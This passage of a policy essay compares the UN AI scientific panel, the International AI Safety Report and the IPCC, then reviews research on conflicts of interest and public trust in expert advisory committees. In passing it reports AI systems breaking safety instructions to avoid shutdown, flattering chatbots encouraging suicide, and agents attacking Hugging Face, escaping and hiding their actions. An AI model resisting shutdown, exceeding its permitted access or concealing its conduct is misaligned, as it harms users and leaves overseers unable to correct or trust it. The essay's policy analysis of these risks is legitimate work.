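The members' most serious claim about risks was that nobody can scientifically guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions. In laboratory tests, some systems had broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. The members also warned about cyberattacks, surveillance, fake sexual images of children and chatbots that flatter users to the point of encouraging suicide.

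The panel's geographical range is most useful in its discussion of who benefits from AI. The members note that most evidence about AI's effects comes from rich, English-speaking countries and may not apply elsewhere. Results can differ even between rich countries. Employment among young American workers in the jobs most exposed to AI fell by about 15% relative to others, but Danish researchers found almost no effect on jobs or wages. Machine translation for Tigrinya, a language with seven to nine million speakers in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, turned "smallpox" into "syphilis" and "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". An assessment written mainly by people who work on frontier models could easily have missed these errors.

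### Long-term uncertainty and disagreement

The members were much less precise about the long term. They expected more capable models and early agents in the short term, then networks of agents and systems that can reason about cause and effect, and in the long term "self-improving agents" and exponential acceleration. They didn't say how many years each stage might take or how likely it was, so it will be hard to tell later whether they were right. Elsewhere they wrote that the field was advancing towards self-improving systems, as if that were settled. They mentioned artificial general intelligence only in passing, as one of the things people have meant by "AI".

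The members handled economic forecasts better. Some economists expect AI to add less than 1% to productivity over ten years, while others expect economies to be 5% to 7% larger. In one extreme scenario, machines take over nearly all work, output rises about tenfold and wages fall sharply. The members also cited a large survey of economists, AI researchers and forecasters, who disagreed mostly about how labour markets would absorb AI, not about how fast AI would improve. A finance minister can learn what to watch from this, but not from a single average forecast.

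No member's dissent appears in the report. A notice at the front says that it represents a "broad consensus" and that no member necessarily endorses every point. The notice also describes the agreement as "broad, but not unilateral", presumably meaning "not unanimous". The report lists subjects on which the panel lacked the evidence to reach confident conclusions, including productivity, labour markets and biological weapons. But readers can't tell whether all 40 members accepted the warnings about losing control of AI or whether, say, ten had doubts. The published rules on disagreements that the British delegate requested would have been useful here.

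### From Geneva to Barbados

The panel's report came out five days before the first Global Dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, and more than 30 panel members planned to attend. Under the meeting's rules, governments could discuss the report but had no text to approve. Each dialogue ends with a summary by its two co-chairs, who in 2026 were diplomats from El Salvador and Estonia. Governments could therefore comment on the report in Geneva without committing themselves to anything or changing its text.

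Developing countries got much of what their delegates had asked for in February. China had wanted the panel to treat capacity-building as a core issue, and the members devoted a good deal of space to the computing power, skills and language coverage that poorer countries lack. Governments will face a harder task in 2027, when they try to agree on priorities. The panel's next annual report is due in time for the second dialogue, in New York that May (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*).

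Before then, on 21 September, the members published a brief about the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, as world leaders gathered in New York. In the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio said that three conditions for losing control of AI had come together in a real system: a goal that people didn't intend, the ability to pursue it, and surroundings that allowed it.

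The panel offered two interpretations of the attack. One was that somebody had neglected basic cybersecurity. The more worrying one was that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. Members didn't predict a severe loss of control, but they refused to treat the uncertainty as reassuring. The panel worked fast for an international body, but Oweke notes that briefs get less scientific scrutiny than annual reports, and the panel released this one before editing it. The press release's claim that the traditional model of safeguarding is "unravelling" is a strong conclusion to draw mainly from one incident, even with the wider research that the brief cites.

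In November, at a summit in Barbados, Guterres asked governments to work on a common framework for managing AI risks. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* reports that he wanted the framework, with independent oversight, in place by the next year. In his closing appeal, quoted in dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*, he asked governments only to begin discussions. He was due to leave office at the end of December, so his successor will have to decide how hard to push for the framework.

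### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report began at the AI summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, where governments backed a review, led by Bengio, of the science of AI safety. He and his colleagues published an interim version in May 2024 and full editions in January 2025 and February 2026. Around 100 experts contribute to each edition, and the UK's AI Security Institute provides the secretariat.

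About 30 countries, together with the EU, the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) and the UN, nominate people to an advisory panel that comments on drafts of the International AI Safety Report. The writers consider the comments but have full discretion over the content. A government's nominee can argue that a passage exaggerates a risk, but the government can't remove the passage. Like the UN panel, the writers don't recommend particular policies.

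The International AI Safety Reports have a narrower subject than the UN panel. They cover what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how people can reduce them, but leave out most of its benefits. At a summit in India in February 2026, Bengio said the main change since the 2025 edition was the rise of agents that work for long periods, use passwords and the internet, and interact with each other with less human oversight (Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026)).

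The International AI Safety Report has been clearer than the UN panel about disagreement over loss of control. Its 2025 edition reported that some experts considered loss of control implausible, some thought it likely, and others saw a modest chance that deserved attention because the harm could be so great. The UN panel wrote that the risk grows significantly as systems act more independently, but did not describe this range of opinion.

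Even a yearly report can be out of date when it appears. After the writers had finished the 2025 edition, OpenAI announced much better results from a new model, o3, and Bengio had to add a note about the results. Later in 2025, his team began publishing short updates between editions.

### Are two assessments better than one?

In their report, the UN panel's members argued for a separate assessment. They described other groups' work as valuable but limited by geography, subject or lack of continuity, and called the UN the foremost forum for risks that cross borders. They also noted that theirs was the only permanent UN body assigned to assess AI regularly, an argument that will persuade only people who already want the UN to do it.

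A better argument for having both groups is that they are good at different things. An official who needs to know whether safeguards on frontier models work will probably get more from the International AI Safety Report. A health minister in Ethiopia may learn more from the UN panel, and may trust it more because Ethiopia has a member and a vote in the Assembly that appointed it. Having both also provides some backup, since the UN panel could lose its mandate in 2027 or 2028 and the International AI Safety Report depends heavily on the British government.

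The main argument against having both is that they aren't very independent. Bengio leads one and helps lead the other. The UN panel's members repeatedly cite the International AI Safety Report, including for their central idea, the "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act early may lack good evidence but those that wait for it may act too late. When the two groups agree, a minister might think that two scientific bodies had independently reached the same conclusion, although one partly relied on the other. Both also take up the time of a small number of experts.

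Keeping both the UN panel and the International AI Safety Report seems reasonable, provided readers don't mistake one for a check on the other. Giving one of them a different chair would help. The United States took part in the 2025 report but reportedly declined to back the 2026 edition, about nine days before it voted against the UN panel's members.

### How far the climate comparison goes

The usual model for an international scientific panel is the IPCC, which governments and scientists have used since 1988 to assess climate research. Governments help choose its questions, review its drafts and approve its summary for policymakers line by line, at a meeting where every delegation can object. They don't do this for the UN panel's assessment or the International AI Safety Report.

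| | UN panel on AI | International AI Safety Report | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the authors | The Secretary-General proposes them and the General Assembly appoints them | The chair | A bureau of scientists whom governments elect, mostly from government nominees |
| What governments do with drafts | They have no formal role | Their nominees comment | They review the drafts |
| Who approves the summary | The panel | The writers, led by the chair | Governments, with authors checking that it fits the science |
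| Time between full reports | One year | About one year | Six to seven years |

When governments approve a summary line by line, some of its content can be lost. In Berlin in April 2014, delegates removed figures that grouped countries' emissions by income, because some governments feared the effect on climate negotiations. The figures stayed in the full report, which governments accept without rewriting. But once governments have approved a summary, they can't easily dismiss it as the opinion of a few scientists. The United States can dismiss anything the UN's AI panel publishes on those grounds.

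A vote on every line might not have persuaded the Americans. IPCC delegates work by consensus, and a government that rejected the AI panel altogether might have used an approval meeting to block the report. Approval would also have taken time. Long reviews work for the IPCC because the basic findings of climate science change slowly, but an AI report that took six years would describe systems that few people still used.

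Governments also have less control over the panel's rules under the faster arrangement. As Oweke points out, the IPCC has a plenary of all its member states that sets rules on conflicts of interest and on how authors write reports. The AI panel has no such plenary, so a government that dislikes one of its rules has no formal way to change it. The government can complain when the co-chairs answer questions in the General Assembly, up to twice a year, or try to end the panel at the coming review.

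Copying the IPCC's procedures wouldn't solve the AI panel's problem with evidence either. Climate scientists can use decades of public measurements from weather stations, ships and satellites. A few companies hold much of the information the AI panel needs, and the panel's members have no right to ask for it.

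## How membership affects advice and public trust

The UN panel's members can't demand information from AI companies. Other panels have tried to get it by giving seats to company employees. Whether that is wise depends on whether changing a panel's members would change its advice, and whether it would make the public more likely to accept that advice. People often confuse these two questions, and researchers have hardly studied either on AI panels. The best evidence about advice comes from committees that vote on new drugs, and much of the evidence about acceptance comes from experiments on parliamentary hearings.

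### Votes on new drugs

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) often asks a committee of outside experts, mostly doctors and biomedical researchers, whether it should approve a drug. The members vote on specific questions and report their financial ties to the sponsor (the company seeking approval) and its competitors. Researchers can therefore check whether members with these ties vote differently from colleagues who heard the same evidence.

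Pham-Kanter (2014), in *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees*, examined 15,739 votes that 1,379 committee members cast at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011.

| Member's ties | Odds of voting for the sponsor, relative to members with no ties |
|---|---|
| Financial interest in the sponsor only | 1.49 times |
| Interests in both the sponsor and a competitor | 1.16 times (could easily be chance) |
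| Seat on an advisory board for the sponsor only | 4.97 times |

Having 4.97 times the odds of voting for the sponsor doesn't mean being five times as likely to do so. According to The New York Times' *Doctors’ Magical Thinking About Conflicts of Interest* (2014), members overall had a 52% chance of voting the sponsor's way, or odds of about 1.08 (0.52/0.48). Multiplying those odds by 4.97 gives about 5.4, or a probability of 84%. Among all members with an interest only in the sponsor, the probability was 63%.

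The advisory board estimate is large but imprecise. Pham-Kanter's significance test implies that the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.6 to 15. The result also doesn't show that the companies' money changed anyone's mind, since a doctor who already believes in a drug is more likely to join the board of the company that makes it.

A single member with a stake in the sponsor rarely decides the outcome, because raising one member's chance of voting yes from 52% to 63% adds only about a tenth of a vote on average. The effect is much larger if everyone on a panel leans the same way. If 13 members vote independently, each with a 52% chance of voting yes, a majority votes yes about 56% of the time. At 63% each, that rises to about 83%. This is only an illustration, since real members hear the same evidence and influence one another, but it suggests that a panel's overall mix matters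 more than whether it has one conflicted member.

*Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* (2019), a study in the *Journal of Law and Economics*, found a less consistent pattern on the same kind of committee. Members with a conflict under the FDA's own narrow definition were slightly more likely to vote for approval, while those with a conflict under a broader definition were significantly less likely to. Members' expertise and other characteristics explained their votes better than their financial ties did. One possible reason for the reversal is that the broader definition includes more of the experts whom every company wants to consult, and that these experts are harder to impress.

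The study also found that average expertise fell sharply after Congress passed a law that in effect kept experts with conflicts of interest off the committees. Contrary to what Congress intended, members then voted for approval more often. The drugs under review may have changed over the same period, so the law may not explain all of the increase. Still, barring people with company ties from AI panels would probably exclude some of the most knowledgeable candidates.

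The committees' votes seem to matter. Daval and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, found that the FDA acted in line with its advisers in a majority of cases between 2010 and 2021. When they differed, the FDA was more likely than its advisers to favour approval. The FDA also asked for votes less often over that period. A review, *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, takes the study as a sign that the FDA uses committees partly to gain public legitimacy, and that it avoids reconvening them before approving a drug they voted against.

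### Members chosen for their politics

A disclosure form can show that a member owns shares, but not that an official chose her because she already agreed with him. In *Outside Advisers Inside Agencies*, Feinstein and Hemel (2020) examined US advisory committees as a whole, with more than 75,000 outside experts on over 1,000 committees. They call these experts a "shallow state" because the committees' composition "ebbs and flows with the political tides", unlike the "deep state" of career officials who stay from one president to the next.

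The two legal scholars mostly approve, because they think committees make agencies more responsive to elections and so help make those agencies legitimate. According to The Regulatory Review's summary of their argument, committees also gather and synthesise information, which may improve policy.

This defence works better for some questions than for others. If voters elect a president who wants the government to spend more on AI for the armed forces, it seems fair that his advisers should help him do it. But an election doesn't change how often a model helps people make a biological weapon, and a panel is not much use if its answer to that question changes with the president. Unfortunately, most questions that governments put to AI panels involve both political goals and facts.

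### Can advisers keep science and politics apart?

Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and law, argued in *The Fifth Branch* (1990) that scientific advisers can't confine their advice to science. She studied scientists who advised the FDA and the Environmental Protection Agency, and found that regulators kept asking them questions that research alone couldn't settle. For example, a panel might have to decide whether an AI system that reads X-rays is accurate enough for hospitals. Trials may show that it misses fewer tumours than doctors do but sends more healthy people for biopsies. The panel would then have to judge how many unnecessary biopsies are acceptable for each extra tumour found, which is not a scientific question.

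Jasanoff used the term *boundary work* for the effort to label some judgements "science" and others "policy". A panel has a reason to label as many of its judgements "science" as it can, because people defer to experts on science. She thought that advisers could still aim for what she called "serviceable truth", knowledge that meets scientific standards well enough to support a reasonable decision without waiting for certainty. If she is right, a panel made up only of scientists still makes political judgements, with no one else taking part in them.

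Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist, was more hopeful that advisers could manage the mixture by being clear about their role. In *The Honest Broker* (2007) he described four roles. If a health minister asks for advice about AI agents in hospitals, they would look roughly like this:

- A *pure scientist* publishes research on how often the agents make mistakes and leaves it there.
- A *science arbiter* answers the minister's factual questions.
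- An *issue advocate* argues for one policy, such as a ban.
- An *honest broker* sets out several policies, from a ban to no new rules, and explains what each would probably do.

Pielke considered all four roles legitimate. He objected to stealth issue advocacy, his term for arguing for a policy while claiming only to report the science. He also thought that committees made better honest brokers than individuals, since members with different views are likely to think of more options. On his account, a panel needs varied members for practical reasons as well as for fairness.

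There are at least two good replies. One, which follows from Jasanoff, is that whoever writes the list of options has already made a political choice, because a minister is unlikely to pick a policy that isn't on it. The other is that laying out every option can be wrong when the evidence strongly favours one. A panel confident that a model would help terrorists could reasonably just say that the company shouldn't release it. Pielke could answer that the panel would then be an open advocate, which he allows. But the panel would still have to decide when to stop brokering, and members with different interests will disagree about that too.

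### Company influence on AI policy

Research on AI itself has mostly looked at company influence in general. Wei and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how companies might capture US regulation, or turn it to their own benefit at the public's expense. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, or influence over which problems officials work on. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, ten mentioned influence over academics, and nine mentioned control over the information that reaches officials. These are informed opinions from a small group, and they don't measure how much any company changed a law. Agenda-setting is relevant to panels because a member can help choose what the panel studies before anyone votes.

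*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that policymakers know they don't understand the technology, so they turn to people who do, and the dominant companies that supply this expertise have a stake in what is decided. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that AI companies are far from the only danger, because AI also threatens the income of teachers, doctors, lawyers, media companies and many others, all of whom could try to sway a central regulator. That is a fair warning about who else might want a seat on an advisory panel, but the companies' stake is just as large, and few of the other groups know as much about unreleased models.

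In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) tested part of the worry about information by checking whether companies were flooding officials with technical material. They used language models to extract the sources cited in 2,664 substantial public comments on 40 US government proposals and requests for information about AI. Business comments contained less technical material than those from universities or civil society groups. At equal length, university comments cited 2.4 times as many sources as business comments, and civil society comments cited 2.3 times as many. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate that businesses did.

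Businesses also did not stand out for citing their own work. About half of their comments did so at least once, but self-citation was common among all types of commenters, and 38 organisations of various kinds accounted for more than half of it. The researchers noticed that trade associations, which often speak for the same businesses, cited legal sources at over three times the businesses' rate, so companies may leave legal citations to them.

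These results are only partly reassuring. The main thing a company can offer is unpublished knowledge, which citation counts don't measure. An engineer who tells an official what happened in last month's tests has no paper to cite. Tran and colleagues also treat citation habits as a clue to who is, in Pielke's terms, brokering and who is advocating, but an advocate can easily cite fifty papers in support of one policy.

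Governments differ widely in how they use company expertise. People from industry and investment dominate Trump's PCAST, while the EU bars employees of AI providers from its scientific panel. The two panels have not yet advised on the same question, so their advice cannot be compared to show what difference this makes.

### How people judge a lopsided consultation

The second issue is whether the public cares. Rasmussen and Reher (2022), in *(Inequality in) Interest Group Involvement and the Legitimacy of Policy Making*, ran an experiment with 9,357 people in Britain, the United States and Germany. Each person read about two invented decisions, one on tax cuts for makers of hybrid cars and one on limits to sugar in drinks. The experiment randomly varied whether parliament had invited equal numbers of business groups and "cause groups" (environmental or consumer organisations), more of one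 than the other, or neither. It also varied whether each side got the policy it wanted and what most of the public thought.

Respondents then rated, on a five-point scale, whether the process was fair and democratic and took all relevant views into account.

| Whom parliament invited | Average rating compared with equal numbers |
|---|---|
| More cause groups than business groups | 0.33 points lower |
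| More business groups than cause groups | 0.49 points lower |
| Neither | Almost 1 point lower |

People disliked imbalance in either direction, but they disliked it more when business had the advantage. Those who saw business groups as rich and unrepresentative of society tended to object most. Still, inviting nobody was far worse than holding an unbalanced hearing.

The outcome affected these ratings too, and respondents rated the process highest when both sides got the policy they wanted. But when parliament invited mostly business groups and then adopted the policy that consumer groups wanted, respondents generally still rated the process lower because of the imbalance. They rated it lower still when business groups dominated the hearing and also got the policy they wanted. This fits Schmidt's claim that good results can't make up for a biased process, but partly because the questions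 were about the process. Respondents who thought a hearing was unfair might still accept the resulting law.

Respondents judged parliamentary hearings they had just read about in a short text, not an expert panel, and most people never learn who sat on such a panel. Terwel, Harinck and colleagues (2010) studied something closer to an expert panel in three experiments on policy for capturing and storing carbon dioxide. Students trusted the decision-maker more, and accepted the decision more readily, if different interest groups had an equal chance to express their opinions. Rasmussen and Reher, who review this work, describe the setting as a fictional advisory body and note that it made no significant difference whether industry or environmental groups dominated.

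Other researchers have found stronger objections to business. In a study of EU regulatory agencies by Beyers and Arras, also reviewed by Rasmussen and Reher, people thought that a process in which officials heard only from business was no more legitimate than one in which they heard from neither business nor consumer organisations, and less legitimate than one in which they heard only from consumer organisations. Rasmussen and Reher (2024) found in a follow-up, *Public opinion towards Interest groups*, that people with ties to cause groups were especially sensitive to how well those groups were represented. A campaigner's anger about an AI panel may therefore not reflect what the average citizen thinks of it.

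### A minister who replaced an entire panel

In June 2025 the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., removed all 17 members of the committee that advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on vaccines and appointed replacements. He had claimed, based on a 25-year-old congressional report about a single vaccine, that 97% of the committee's members had conflicts of interest.

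The government had already largely solved the problem Kennedy described. *Conflicts of Interest in Federal Vaccine Advisory Committees* (Kanter, Mankowitz and Lurie, 2025) draws on the committee's records for 99 voting meetings. The share of attending members who had reported a conflict fell from 42.8% in 2000 to 5% in 2024. Most conflicts involved research funding. Since 2016, fewer than 1% of members had reported consulting income, shares or royalties.

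Trust in the CDC was lower after Kennedy replaced the committee than it had been in 2023, though a new committee might have helped if conflicts of interest were what made people distrust the agency. In January 2026, less than half of the 1,426 adults polled by the research organisation KFF trusted the CDC on vaccines, down from 63% in September 2023, according to CIDRAP's *Trust in CDC near pandemic-era low after vaccine schedule changes*. TechTarget reports that trust fell from 88% to 55% among Democrats and from 61% to 46% among independents, but rose slightly among Republicans, from 40% to 43%. A federal judge later found that Kennedy had probably broken the law by replacing the members, and invalidated the new committee's decisions.

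The decline can't all be blamed on the committee. The CDC also lost several leaders and cut the number of diseases against which it recommends vaccinating all children. Many people also weren't following the details. In a KFF poll taken after the replacement, 40% didn't know enough to say whether Kennedy had changed vaccine policy.

Other polls suggest that people distinguish between experts and the politicians who appoint them. Scientific American reported a survey of 1,650 adults in which 67% had confidence in scientists at federal health agencies, but only 43% had confidence in the heads of those agencies. In another poll, described in PBS's *Only half of U.S. adults trust the CDC's public health recommendations*, 68% thought that leaders' personal beliefs influenced the CDC's advice. A president who picks an AI panel to suit his views could face the same suspicion, even if its members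 owned no shares in AI companies.

### Whom people trust on AI

Surveys about AI usually cover governments and companies, not advisory panels. In the Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 62% of American adults had little or no confidence that the government would regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or no confidence that companies would develop and use it responsibly. The AI experts Pew surveyed were nearly as doubtful, at 53% and 55%. Later that year, in a Pew survey of 25 countries, a median of 53% trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China.

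In a 2025 Gallup poll, 72% of Americans said independent experts should test AI systems for safety, far more than chose the government or the companies. This is limited evidence of support for advisory panels, because "independent experts" is an appealing phrase and respondents didn't have to decide whether a professor with a Google grant qualifies. The question was also about testing, which is easier to leave to specialists than decisions about which research to fund or restrict.

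### Who should have a seat?

The argument for company insiders has four premises:

1. Good advice about frontier models requires facts that companies haven't published.
2. Employees will share those facts if they are on the panel.
3. The panel can't get the facts in another way.
4. The extra knowledge outweighs the effect of the employees' stake.

The first premise is right, as the companies' late disclosure of the 2026 escapes by AI agents showed. The second is much weaker, because employees must keep their employer's secrets and a US panel normally meets in public. The third depends on the country. The EU's AI Office can demand documents, while most panels can only ask for them. Even so, a panel can question employees as witnesses without letting them approve its conclusions. Similarly, at FDA advisory committee meetings, the sponsor presents its data and answers questions, and the industry's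 representative on the committee has no vote.

The drug studies make the fourth premise hard to assess for AI. Pham-Kanter found no significant bias among members with ties to both a sponsor and its competitors, perhaps because those interests conflicted. Executives from rival AI companies might likewise balance one another when advising on which company should get a contract, but not on a question such as who should pay for the harm AI causes, since all their employers would like to pay less.

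The same problem affects academics. People usually want them on panels because they seem independent, but companies fund a good deal of AI research, sponsor conferences, and control much of the computing power and data that academics need. A professor with grants from three AI companies has less reason to favour one of them, but she may still hesitate to recommend something all three would oppose. Excluding everyone in her position would probably deprive the panel of expertise, as excluding conflicted experts did at the FDA. It seems better to publish the grants and make sure some members don't depend on company funding.

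Members of the public can give an advisory committee more standing, as they did on the recombinant DNA committee. This assumes that they speak for the people the decision will affect. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that. It covers 234 FDA drug committee meetings from 2013 to 2022. At 38% of them, a patient or consumer representative was active in an advocacy group that took money from drug companies, and at 11%, the group had received money from the sponsor of the drug under review.

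Representatives often didn't disclose these ties at the meetings. The FDA form on which members report their interests has a section for such ties, but it is headed "Other Involvements", takes up about 2% of the form and doesn't mention advocacy groups. Kanter and Mankowitz counted the ties but didn't examine whether they changed any votes. A consumer group on an AI panel could have a similar problem if a foundation or company with an interest in AI pays the group's staff.

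Public members also need time and help. An executive on a panel can ask her employees to read a 200-page draft and suggest changes, but a nurse on the same panel has to read it after work and may have no one to tell her which paragraphs matter. Unless the government pays her and gives her access to staff, her presence may make the panel look more representative without much affecting what it writes.

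A balanced panel will be limited to vague text only if it also has a rule or custom of consensus. If every faction can block a sentence, the panel keeps only wording that nobody objects to, such as "critical concerns", which each member can read differently. The EU's expert group chose that term over "red lines" largely for this reason. But a balanced panel can vote instead. FDA committees also contain people who disagree, and Kanter and Mankowitz cite a finding that at least 60% of their votes are not unanimous. An official can learn more from an eight-to-five vote on a clear question, with the reasons on both sides, than from a paragraph that all 13 members could sign.

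A panel can vote on whether the evidence shows that a particular safeguard works, but it is harder to write a yes-or-no question about where AI will be in twenty years. Members could instead each estimate the probability of a given outcome and publish the full range of estimates. Some members would turn out to be wrong in public, which company employees and officials may be especially reluctant to accept.
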